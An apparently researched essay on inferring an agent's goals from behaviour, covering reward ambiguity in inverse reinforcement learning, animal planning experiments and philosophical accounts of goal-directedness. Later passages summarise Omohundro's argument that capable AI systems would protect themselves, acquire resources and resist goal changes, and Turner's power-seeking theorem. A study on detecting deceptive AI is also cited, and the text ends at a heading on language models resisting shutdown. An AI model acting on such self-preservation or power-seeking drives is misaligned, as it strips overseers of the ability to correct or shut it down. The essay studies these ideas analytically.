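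Suppose the gate between the garden and the porch begins to stick, so that the dog gets through only half the times it heads for the porch. If the 18 points in R′ are for *arriving* at the porch, a failed attempt earns nothing and the dog still ends up in the kitchen. But if the points are for *heading* there, the dog earns 18 every time it pushes at the gate. Its best policy is then to turn back whenever it gets through, so that it can push again, and it never enters the kitchen. While the gate worked, the dog arrived at the porch every time it headed there, so the observer could not tell which of the two earned the points.

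Attaching rewards to arrivals makes shaping harmless, but it creates a different ambiguity when an action can have more than one result. Suppose a monkey prefers pressing a lever, which delivers a grape or a nut with equal probability, to taking a slice of apple worth 4. A grape could be worth 10 and a nut 0, or the other way round, because only the average affects the monkey's choice. If the machine runs out of nuts and delivers only grapes, the monkey will keep pressing if a grape is worth 10 but switch to apple if it is worth 0.

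Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Whatever values we assign to all the actions whose possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives those actions exactly those values. Without further assumptions, then, old behaviour places no limit on how the agent might value those actions.

### Three dogs with one policy

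So far the observer has assumed that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described an agent as a reward function together with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

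Imagine three dogs that all walk to the kitchen. The first wants to be there, has reward function R, and plans well. The second hates the kitchen and has reward function −R, but always picks the option it likes least. The third wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. An observer can't tell them apart by changing the layout, because the second dog will act like the first in every layout, and so will the third if its routine is detailed enough.

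Most people would reject the second and third explanations as needlessly strange. The usual justification is *Occam's razor*, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns a program for the first dog into a program for the second, so the two are almost equally simple.

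The third dog's program has to describe the policy and add "always do this". Any explanation of the dog's behaviour must contain enough information to work out the policy, so none can be much shorter than this program. The same is true of the program for a short-sighted dog that is rewarded for each action in its policy. Occam's razor therefore gives little reason to prefer the first dog to the others.

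Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a reasonable account of a human being would be longer than these empty ones, because it would have to include the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to specify how much stronger. They argue for this plausible claim but don't prove it. Even the near-tie they did prove depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is one character long. That wouldn't help an observer who doesn't already know the right answer.

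If the third dog copes with many different gardens, the shortest program for its routine might well be one that searches for the shortest route to the kitchen. The goal would then still be there, inside what the explanation calls a routine. This is a fair objection to treating the third dog as aimless, but it doesn't help with the second dog, because maximising R and minimising −R are the same calculation.

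Any of these explanations is enough to predict the dog's behaviour, but someone who wants to help the dog needs to know whether to open the kitchen door or shut it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever a helper in this position does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### How far assumptions about rationality go

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Some may reply that this matters little, since the assumptions are easy to defend.

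The meaning of "want" gives us a reason to reject the hypothesis that the dog hates the kitchen. If a state leads a dog to the kitchen by whatever route is open, it is odd to call that state a hatred of kitchens. This resembles Duff's point about intentions. Natural selection is a weaker reason, because it acts on what animals do, and a dog that hates the kitchen does the same as one that wants to be there.

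This reply works when the planner is supposed to be backwards in everything. Real people are irrational only some of the time, which makes the assumptions less secure. A beginner who loses at chess in ten moves could have been trying to lose and playing very well, but we reject that explanation because we expect beginners to make mistakes. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes is harder to judge. She may value smoking more than her health, or she may be failing to do what she wants, and reasonable people disagree about which is more common. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In another study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

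*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating an irrational agent as rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring its behaviour altogether. It also reports that irrational behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer models it correctly. Skalse and colleagues' results help to explain this. An agent that never makes mistakes will choose a reward of 10 over 9 as reliably as it chooses 10 over 1. An erratic agent makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so an observer can use its mistakes to infer how strongly it prefers one reward to the other, but only if she knows how erratic it is.

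One way to learn how people plan is to watch them when their goal is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a study that estimated people's skill at a driving task by assuming that they wanted to avoid obstacles. The paper proposes training a program on many examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to infer the reward directly. This replaces a general theory of rationality with evidence, which is an improvement, but it still assumes that people plan the same way when their goals are unknown and that the rewards in the training examples are correct.

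### Belief and desire together

The observer also has to work out what the agent believes. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella. She may think there is a 50% chance of rain and that getting wet would be 4 times as bad as carrying the umbrella, or she may think there is a 5% chance and that getting wet would be 40 times as bad. Either way, the expected harm of leaving it at home is twice the nuisance of carrying it, so she takes it.

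If the true chance of rain is 5% and the observer assumes that the woman knows this, he will conclude that she finds getting wet more than 20 times as bad as carrying an umbrella. This explains her behaviour perfectly, but it is wrong if she finds getting wet only 4 times as bad and overestimates the chance of rain. Rawat and Rust warn about errors of this kind. They also note that observers who already know the reward can recover beliefs, as with tennis players deciding where to serve. A forecast would help the observer of the umbrella. If the woman trusts a forecast of a 10% chance of rain, she will leave the umbrella at home if getting wet is 4 times as bad as carrying it, and take it if getting wet is 40 times as bad.

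Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem is worse for language models than for animals. They say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer infer the third. Observers can usually guess what an animal wants, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most cases, so they can use its actions to infer its beliefs. Nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any. Smith and colleagues compare the suggestion that it tries to reduce its training errors to the claim that every animal tries to maximise its genetic fitness, and neither aim is likely to guide a particular act. A language model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the wording of a prompt. An observer therefore knows the model's action but not the belief or desire behind it.

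The contrast between animals and language models seems right, though it is less sharp than it first appears. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. Play is not one of the four drives, so the owner could not have used the list to work out what the dog wanted. Smith and colleagues also accept that there is often considerable uncertainty about what animals believe. Still, observers of animals have a short list that is right most of the time, and there isn't yet one as reliable for language models.

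Knowing the goal would not always be enough to predict an AI system either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. The observer knows this goal and has seen the effects of both treatments, and the AI predicts those effects correctly. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

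Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that fit all the observations. In one, the second treatment works for four-fifths of these patients and the first treatment for one-fifth. In the other, the second treatment works for two-fifths and the first for four-fifths. The observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a decision in such cases. Broadly, ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common where the observer watched the AI.

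### What makes a goal recoverable

The most direct solution is to watch the same agent in different environments. Amin and Singh separate ambiguities that experiments can remove from those that come only from how we write rewards down. For example, giving four states the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 describes the same preferences as giving them 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. They proved that an experimenter who can design any environment can recover the agent's rewards, except for their scale and starting point, from a small number of environments that grows only logarithmically. This does not work for an agent that is indifferent to everything, since it may do anything.

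So few choices are needed because each one can halve the range of values a state could have. An observer can set the value of the agent's best state at 1 and its worst at 0, then offer it a choice between a third state for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If the agent takes the certain option, the third state is worth more than 0.5, and the next gamble can offer a 75% chance of the best. Ten such choices fix the value to within about a thousandth. This assumes that the agent never makes a mistake and knows the odds, which raises the problem with the umbrella again.

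Experimenters can rarely design any environment they like. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough to recover a noisy agent's reward function up to an added constant, provided the agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Two different discount rates can also be enough. Both methods recover the function's scale as well, because the observer is assumed to know how erratic the agent is. For example, the sticking gate provided a second environment, which separated R from the version of R′ that rewards pushing.

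Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves open the possibility that no reward function fits both policies. Finding that none does would mean that the agent's reward had changed between the two environments or that its choices don't follow the assumed pattern. But this test can't detect a planner that is backwards in everything, because its choices match a rational planner's in both environments.

Restricting what the reward can depend on also helps. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered up to a constant. If the dog's reward may depend only on where it arrives, R is allowed, since it gives 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, but R′ is ruled out, since it gives 0 for arriving in the garden from the garden and −20 for arriving there from the porch. The restriction suits a dog on its way to dinner,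 but not a priest walking around an altar, because the priest cares about the walking itself.

Recent theorems have extended these results without removing the basic ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general states and actions, such as continuous positions and speeds, but an observer of a single environment can still recover the reward only up to shaping and changes to events that never occur. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers agents that respond to each other and has the more modest aim of finding a reward that leads to nearly the same best responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

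*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes watching the same agent in different groups, instead of in a second environment, and discarding any reward that explains its behaviour in one group but not in another. If the agent cares only about itself, this can recover its reward up to a constant. If a man carries his neighbour's shopping because he cares about her, the observer also has to find out what she wants.

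## Tools, preparation and the manner of a movement

An observer with a short list of candidate goals can learn a lot from a single choice if it suits one goal much better than the others. Suppose a woman sets off up a mountain, either to cross the glacier or to have lunch at the restaurant beside it. If she packed an ice axe, she is probably going to cross the glacier. If she packed cash, she could be doing either, because both trips cost money.

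A tool reveals a goal to the extent that it costs the agent something to bring and is of little use for the other candidate goals. The choice rule from Baker's mazes, in which cheaper options are more probable, turns this into a likelihood ratio. Let c be the cost of bringing the tool and b(G) the trouble it saves if the agent has goal G. With β set to 1,

P(brings the tool | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(c − b(G)))

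The table applies this to the woman, with invented costs and benefits.

| What she does | Cost | Benefit for glacier | Benefit for lunch | P if glacier | P if lunch | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries an axe up from the valley | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 55 |
| Leaves an axe strapped to her rucksack | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Walks back to a cash machine | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |

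If she always keeps an axe on her rucksack, the observer learns little from seeing it there, because she might not bother to take it off before lunch. She would walk to the cash machine for either goal, so the observer learns nothing from that walk, even though it is as much trouble as carrying the axe.

English law treats tools similarly. Under section 25 of the Theft Act 1968, it is an offence to carry an article away from home for use in a burglary or theft. Proof that the article was made or adapted for that use counts as evidence that the defendant was carrying it for that purpose. A screwdriver has many honest uses, so prosecutors need further evidence, such as what the defendant was doing with it and at what time of night.

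The ratio of 55 compares only two goals. The woman may be returning the axe to a friend who works at the restaurant, or heading for lunch in the false belief that the path is icy. So a specialised tool is best evidence of how the agent expects to use it, and the observer still has to work out what goal that use serves.

### Tools kept for later

When an agent uses a tool immediately, an observer can usually see its purpose. Keeping a tool for tomorrow would be evidence of a future goal that the observer cannot yet see, and psychologists have long argued about whether any animal other than humans has such goals.

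Many experiments on planning in animals are versions of the *spoon test*, named after an Estonian folktale. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the test, an animal that has seen a problem must choose the right tool before it is needed and keep it until then.

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested bonobos and orangutans. Science News' *Mental Leap* describes the first experiment. Three apes of each species had learned to release grapes from a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. Each ape then entered a room where a transparent panel blocked the container. It could take the pipe or any of three useless objects. The experimenters led it out, cleared away whatever it had left behind, and let it back in an hour later with the panel gone. The ape could get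 the grapes only if it had taken the pipe with it and brought it back.

The apes did this in 7 of 16 trials on average, but one did it 15 times and another only twice. The best orangutan and the best bonobo then had to wait 14 hours overnight. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that the orangutan came back with the right tool seven times and the bonobo eight times. Later accounts say each had 12 trials. In another experiment, using a hook, apes succeeded without seeing the apparatus when they chose the tool.

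Mulcahy and Call also tested whether apes would carry a tool merely because food tended to follow. In a control experiment, the apes had nothing to use the hook on and received the reward simply for bringing it back. They rarely did so, in 2 of 16 trials by one count, which suggests that the other apes had carried the hook in order to use it.

An orangutan once brought back the wrong object and reshaped it until it worked as a key. This is only an anecdote, but the reshaping is better evidence of the goal than picking up the pipe, because it takes effort and is of little use except for opening the container.

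Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran similar tests on five hand-raised ravens. Ravens don't habitually use tools in the wild, so instinct was unlikely to explain any success. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. Later, in a different place, they chose between the useful object and three useless ones, then waited 15 minutes for a chance to use the one they had chosen. They chose and used the stone in 79% of trials on average. One raven lowered this figure by inventing a way to open the box without a stone. In the trading version, the ravens took the token 143 times out of 144 and exchanged 78% of the tokens they took. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token.

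The experimenters then added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens chose the stone or the token over the food about 73% of the time, although they always took the food when neither object was available. When they could use the stone or token at once, they chose it every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that if the object had a fixed attraction, the ravens would have chosen it equally often whether they could use it at once or had to wait.

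### Did the animal want the tool or the food?

An ape that picks up the pipe may be preparing to open the container, or it may just find the pipe attractive because pipes have led to grapes before. Either explanation makes the ape likely to take the pipe, so the choice does little to distinguish them. Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist quoted by Science News, made this objection to the ape study. The apes had trained with the pipe and had no experience with the other objects. Most of them brought it back consistently only from about halfway through the experiment, which is what gradual learning would produce.

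Sara Shettleworth defended such explanations in *Clever animals and killjoy explanations in comparative psychology* (2010). She complained that researchers often treat simple mechanisms as a disappointment, even though simple and unconscious processes also drive much of what people do. Osvath and Persson conceded in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) that apes in a trading experiment may have chosen the right item only because training had strongly associated it with reward.

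Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested how far learned value could go by simulating both the ape and the raven experiments. In his model, anything that comes before food gradually acquires some of the food's value. If w is the learned value of an object or situation, u′ the built-in value of what follows it, and w′ the learned value of what follows it, then each experience changes w by

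Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Lind set the food's value at 6 and the learning rate α at 0.2. If we ignore a small cost for each action, the first success with the stone raises the learned value of the box from 0 to 1.2. On the next trial the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the stone's value rises to 0.24. The food then raises the box's value to 2.16. After enough trials the stone is worth almost as much as the food. A similar equation updates the value of each action, and the animal usually takes the action with the highest value.

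This model includes no representation of the future, but its simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance. They also passed up the small piece of food, which Lind valued at 2, once training had made the stone worth more. The model also reproduced the effect of the delay, because taking the stone led to a reward more often when the bird could use it at once. A simpler model in which objects could not acquire value failed completely.

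The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone and fitted the apes' control experiment worst. Lind suggests that the control apes had less chance to learn the connection because a long time passed between picking up the hook and receiving the reward, and they never used the hook in between. That is possible, but it only weakens the control and gives no reason to think the apes were not planning. Lind's simulations support his conclusion that learned value can't be ruled out.

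In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* (2019), Hampton also denied that the raven study demonstrated planning. Osvath and Kabadayi replied to their critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in a kind of task it isn't specially predisposed to do. Lind points out that his model meets this definition. So some of the disagreement is about what to call planning, and more successful trials of the same kind won't resolve it.

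### Several useful tools, one future problem

A better experiment gives the animal several tools that have all led to food, and varies which one it will need. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports such an experiment, run by a team that included both believers in animal planning and sceptics. It cites an earlier study in which young children chose between two valued objects, only one of which would solve a problem they had just seen. Children under five chose at random, even though they remembered the problem.

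The crows first learned that a stick worked on a tube, a stone on a platform and a hook on a food dispenser. They then practised a fixed sequence with the tube. A crow saw the baited tube for a minute and moved to the next compartment, where five minutes later it could choose among the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. After another ten minutes it could go back to the tube with whatever it had chosen. Four of the nine crows completed the training.

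In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser instead of the tube. The stick had earned them the most food during practice, so a crow that chose the most valuable tool would have taken the stick and scored zero. Three crows chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of their 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would have less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring 7 or more.

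Random choice among all five objects is a weak baseline, however. The stone was right in five trials and the hook in the other five, so a crow that picked randomly between these two would score 7 or more about one time in six. Because the two problems alternated, a crow that started correctly and then switched tools every time would have scored 10 out of 10. Nothing in the training gave the crows an obvious reason to use either strategy, but with only four birds it is hard to rule them out.

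Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely exclude learned associations. Seeing the platform might remind the crow of the stone, for example, even if the crow doesn't imagine using it. They suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. If it wants the stone only for the platform, it should then take the apple.

Even on the less generous explanation, an observer can infer from the crow's choice which problem it saw, and so predict which food it is likely to go for. It is harder to establish whether the crow takes the stone *in order to* get that food, which is the question that matters for calling the food its goal.

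Other kinds of preparation raise the same question. *Apes produce tools for future use* describes an experiment in which apes could make tools before getting limited time at an apparatus. They needed eight tools, one or none, depending on the condition, so the experimenters could compare how many tools the apes made with how many they needed. Scrub jays stored food where they had learned to expect no breakfast, but *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the result did not replicate in Canada jays.

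### The surgeon and the sadist

An observer who sees no tools or preparation may still see the movement itself. How much it can reveal depends on whether she wants to identify only its immediate goal or also the further goals it serves. Brozzo's *Ascribing Proto-Intentions* distinguishes seeing that a hand is reaching to pick up a teacup from attributing to its owner the intention to have a leisurely cup of tea. A movement can be directed at picking up a cup even if what makes it, such as a mechanical arm, has no mental states.

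Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod gave the best-known argument that movements reveal only an agent's immediate intention. In *The motor theory of social cognition: a critique* (2005), they imagined Dr Jekyll as a surgeon who removes appendixes from anaesthetised patients. His alter ego, Mr Hyde, makes exactly the same movements on victims who are awake, because he enjoys their pain. An observer who sees only the hand and scalpel can tell that the man intends to make an incision, but not whether he wants to treat the person or cause pain.

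They were criticising the theory that we understand other people by re-enacting their movements in our own motor system. Monkeys have *mirror neurons*, which fire both when they grasp something and when they see someone else grasp it, and supporters of the theory thought that a similar system lets people recognise intentions. But re-enacting the incision gives the same result for Jekyll and Hyde. The same problem arises if an observer tries out one intention after another and keeps whichever would produce the movement she saw, since the intentions to heal and to hurt would both produce it.

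The argument works because Jacob and Jeannerod stipulate that the movements are identical, which makes their likelihood ratio exactly 1. But the anaesthetic, like the ice axe on the mountain, is still evidence of the man's goal, because anaesthetising someone takes time and skill and defeats the purpose of a man who wants to cause pain.

### Cups and bottles

Marco Iacoboni and colleagues (2005), in *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, tried to show that the mirror system responds to the intention behind an action as well as to the action itself. They scanned 23 people's brains as they watched a hand pick up a cup. In one scene, the table was laid for tea, which suggested that the person was about to drink. In another, tea was over, and the person was probably clearing up. Other clips showed the grasp with no background, or the scenes with no hand. Parts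 of the frontal cortex associated with mirror neurons responded more strongly to a grasp in either scene than to a grasp with no background.

The result does concern an intention beyond picking up the cup. But the state of the table distinguished drinking from clearing up, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone read this intention from the movement. It also doesn't show whether the frontal cortex inferred the intention or responded to an inference already made elsewhere in the brain.

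In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Andrea Cavallo and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can infer an intention from movement alone. *Kinematics* means the measurable course of a movement, such as the height of the wrist or how wide the fingers open. The researchers recorded people reaching for a bottle to drink or pour from it, then showed observers only the reach. Observers could tell the two intentions apart, and did so more easily when the differences between the movements were more pronounced. They relied on only some of the features that could have been used in a statistical model to distinguish the intentions.

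An observer can infer what a person intends to do with an object from how they reach for it, because people plan a grasp for what they will do next, and a comfortable grip for pouring differs slightly from one for drinking. A single reach may still be weak evidence. For example, if an observer identified either intention correctly 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. She would also have the advantage of knowing that the person had only two possible intentions.

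Cavallo's study therefore covers the act that follows the grasp, but not the reason for that act. Someone pouring a drink for a guest may want to be kind or to poison him, and neither goal requires a different grip on the bottle. A 2008 study by Cristina Becchio and colleagues, whose title refers to Jekyll and Hyde, came closer to testing a social goal. People moved differently when they picked up an object to hand it to another person than when they were going to put it on a stand. But a hand and a stand also require different next movements, so the study didn't compare identical acts with different purposes. A further goal can affect a movement without changing the next step, perhaps because the person is nervous or in a hurry. Experiments would have to establish how often this happens, because Jacob and Jeannerod's example can't.

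### Means that suit almost any goal

Money was useless as evidence on the mountain because the woman needed it for both trips. Some means help with most of the goals an agent could have. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers prevented it. His example was a robot built to play chess. It will win no more games if someone switches it off, and it could win more with more computing power. The same reasoning applies to a robot built to prove theorems or make paper clips.

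In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved mathematically that agents of one class tend to seek power. They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall with three rooms. Each room has a different reward, and the agent will stay for good in whichever room it chooses. The highest reward is behind the right door in 18 of the 24 ways to distribute the four rewards. An agent that cares about the long run and chooses perfectly will therefore go right in three-quarters of the cases, whatever the four numbers are.

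Suppose an observer considers the four rooms equally likely goals. If the agent goes left, she knows which room it wants, but if it goes right, she can rule out only one room and the other three remain equally likely. The choice that suits most goals is the one she should have expected, and she learns less from it.

The theorem covers much more complicated environments, but only under similar conditions. The environment must be finite, the agent must choose optimally with full knowledge of its situation, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. For the results about keeping long-run options open, the agent must also give enough weight to the distant future. "Most" goals means most ways of rearranging the rewards, but neither evolution nor training picks goals by rearranging rewards at random. Turner has since criticised the paper's focus on optimal policies, because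 trained systems need not behave optimally.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more limited conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what ideally rational agents would choose if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave more options later and towards choices that leave less to chance, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. The last finding seems right for many ordinary goals. For example, wanting to sit in the garden this afternoon gives someone no reason to spend the morning making money.

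That exception helps the observer. If a man saves half his income for twenty years, his goal is probably expensive or distant, but it could be a boat, a school or his daughter's independence. His saving is good evidence that he plans, unless he has come to value money for itself, as the ravens may have come to value the stone. An observer may not be able to tell a miser from a man saving for a boat by their bank statements until a suitable boat comes up for sale.

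## Persistence when the way is blocked

If the boatyard closes, the man who has been saving for a boat will probably look for another boatyard, while the miser will carry on saving. Obstacles help an observer distinguish what an agent is willing to give up from what it keeps trying to bring about.

In the twentieth century, several psychologists and philosophers wanted to take this idea further and define purpose by how an agent behaves when something gets in its way.

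### Persistence and plasticity

The British psychologist William McDougall listed observable signs of purposive behaviour in animals. Such behaviour continues after the stimulus that started it has gone, varies when it isn't working, and ends when a particular kind of result comes about. McDougall took these as signs of a striving mind. In the 1920s Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied rats in mazes, used the same signs without inferring a striving mind. For Tolman, a rat runs in order to get food if it tries one path after another until it gets the food, and learns to take the quicker paths.

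Engineers were soon building machines that behaved similarly. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow explained such behaviour by *negative feedback*, in which a system detects how far it is from some state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with temperature. Later writers tried to describe the behaviour without tying it to one mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) stressed that the system would have adjusted its action to suit different circumstances. A gunner tracking a plane, for example, would have turned the gun if the plane had turned. Richard Braithwaite (1953) stressed the range of circumstances in which a system reaches the same end, and Ernest Nagel (1961) called such systems "directively organized".

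In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) sets out the definition these writers shared. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome.

- It is *plastic* if and only if it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes.
- It is *persistent* if and only if, for any internal or external disturbance within a certain range, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

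A *disturbance* is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it. A falcon passes both tests for catching prey, because it can start from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or something blocks its path.

The definition doesn't refer to wants or beliefs, so an observer can apply it to a bird, a kidney or a missile. It also doesn't depend on what a designer intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener noted that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer didn't intend this.

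### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl also meets the definition. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that it rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if knocked away, yet nobody thinks it has a goal.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a pendulum that hangs from a balloon. Air pressure changes the balloon's height, which slightly changes the pull of gravity on the pendulum. Two independent variables therefore govern the pendulum, but it still has no goal. A stricter rule might require two independent forces to correct disturbances, as the kidneys and the muscles both correct the amount of water in the blood. But under that rule, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath it would count as having a goal, because gravity and the magnet both pull it back to its resting point.

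Nagel later proposed that the system's own structure must bring about the correction. A governor controls the speed of a steam engine only while it is connected to the engine. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl also depends on the system's structure, since it wouldn't happen if the bowl were broken.

Bedau thinks these attempts fail because they try to define goals without any notion of value. An observer who only wants evidence of a goal doesn't need a definition. The observer can already predict everything the marble does from gravity and the shape of the bowl, so supposing that it wants to be at the bottom makes its behaviour no more probable. Persistence is much better evidence when the agent compensates in a way that no simpler explanation would predict, as when a man whose pump has broken goes to find a bucket.

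### The cat at the mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler published two objections to the definition in 1959 and returned to them in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). One is that agents often pursue things that are absent or out of reach. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The observer can't identify the cat's goal as the outcome of its behaviour, because the behaviour brings about nothing of interest.

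His other objection is that the same behaviour fits many outcomes. The cat's crouching is consistent with trying to catch a mouse or a bird, and if a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after that too. The definition doesn't determine which of these is the goal of the crouching.

In the problem of the missing mouse, which Andrew Woodfield discussed in *Teleology* (1976), a cat waits for a mouse that isn't there. The obvious reply is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Tugby agrees that this is the best option for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour, but doubts that it works. If the cat's owner would have offered it salmon the moment a mouse came out, the cat would have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one.

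We could require that the cat's state of mind stays the same when the mouse appears. But a bird of prey may aim to kill and always miss slightly, so it only wounds its victims. Everything it does and would do suggests that wounding is its goal. We could then add "unless there is an obstacle", but we would have to define "obstacle". If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

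These cases are a much bigger problem for defining a goal than for inferring one from behaviour. A cat waiting for a mouse usually chases one when it appears, so releasing a mouse is a good test of the cat's goal, even if salmon could occasionally make the test fail.

Woodfield's own answer was that a goal is what an agent wants, or the object of some inner state that works like a want, and that the agent acts because it takes the act to lead to that goal. The cat can want a mouse whether or not there is one, and it can want a mouse without also wanting a bird at that moment. Tugby mentions, as a difficulty for accounts that rely on inner representations of a goal, that very simple goal-directed systems don't seem to have any.

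Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a *power*, a real disposition like fragility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a cat can likewise be directed at catching a mouse without ever catching one. On this view, the power explains what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, rather than consisting in facts about what it would do. Tugby admits it is less clear what to say about impossible goals, such as squaring the circle.

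The missing mouse is therefore a serious problem only for someone who defines a goal by what the agent achieves. The problem of multiple goals is harder to avoid, because even if Woodfield or Tugby is right and there is a fact about which outcome the cat is after, the observer still has to infer it from the cat's behaviour.

The principle of efficient action is sometimes enough to identify a goal. A cat that wanted a bird would be unlikely to wait at a mousehole, so its waiting there is much more probable if it wants a mouse. But the principle can't separate outcomes that always occur together. A simple thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and its own metal strip at a particular bend. Correcting one corrects the other, so however long the thermostat persists in an ordinary room, its behaviour won't show which of them it is "for".

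### Learning from failure

An observer can sometimes learn more from failure than from success. When an agent succeeds, everything it has just brought about is a candidate for its goal. If it fails and tries again, the observer can rule out most of those outcomes, because the agent has them already and is still trying. (Practice and play are exceptions, since a child throwing a ball at a wall may want nothing except to throw it.)

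Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1995 that 18-month-olds can infer what someone is trying to do from failed attempts. In one demonstration, an adult seemed to try to pull apart a small dumbbell, but his hand kept slipping off the end, so the toddlers never saw it come apart. When they were given the dumbbell, they usually pulled it apart themselves. Over a set of five toys, they completed the intended acts about as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than toddlers who had seen neither the failures nor the successes. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with pincers made similar slipping movements, and few toddlers then pulled the dumbbell apart.

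The result fits the idea that toddlers infer a goal from a failed attempt, but a failed attempt also draws attention to the parts of a toy that matter. In 2002, Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman found that toddlers did about as well after seeing the relevant parts brought close together as after seeing a failed attempt. Meltzoff's mechanical device partly addresses this problem, because it drew attention to the same parts as the adult did. But the device was also a strange object, and toddlers may be less inclined to copy a machine, whatever they think it is doing.

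Josep Call and colleagues (2004) studied a related ability in chimpanzees. A person passed food through a hole, then stopped. In some trials the person was unwilling to hand it over, and teased the chimpanzee by holding out a grape and pulling it back. In others the person was unable to, for example because the grape kept slipping or something blocked the hole. The chimpanzees were more likely to bang on the panel, and left earlier, when the person was unwilling, although they got no food in either case.

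The chimpanzees must have been responding to something other than the outcome. It may have been what the person was trying to do. But people also move their hands differently when teasing than when being clumsy, and chimpanzees that people have fed for years could have learned which movements tend to come before food. Call and colleagues used several versions of each condition, which makes it harder to explain the result by any single movement.

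### Language models that resisted shutdown

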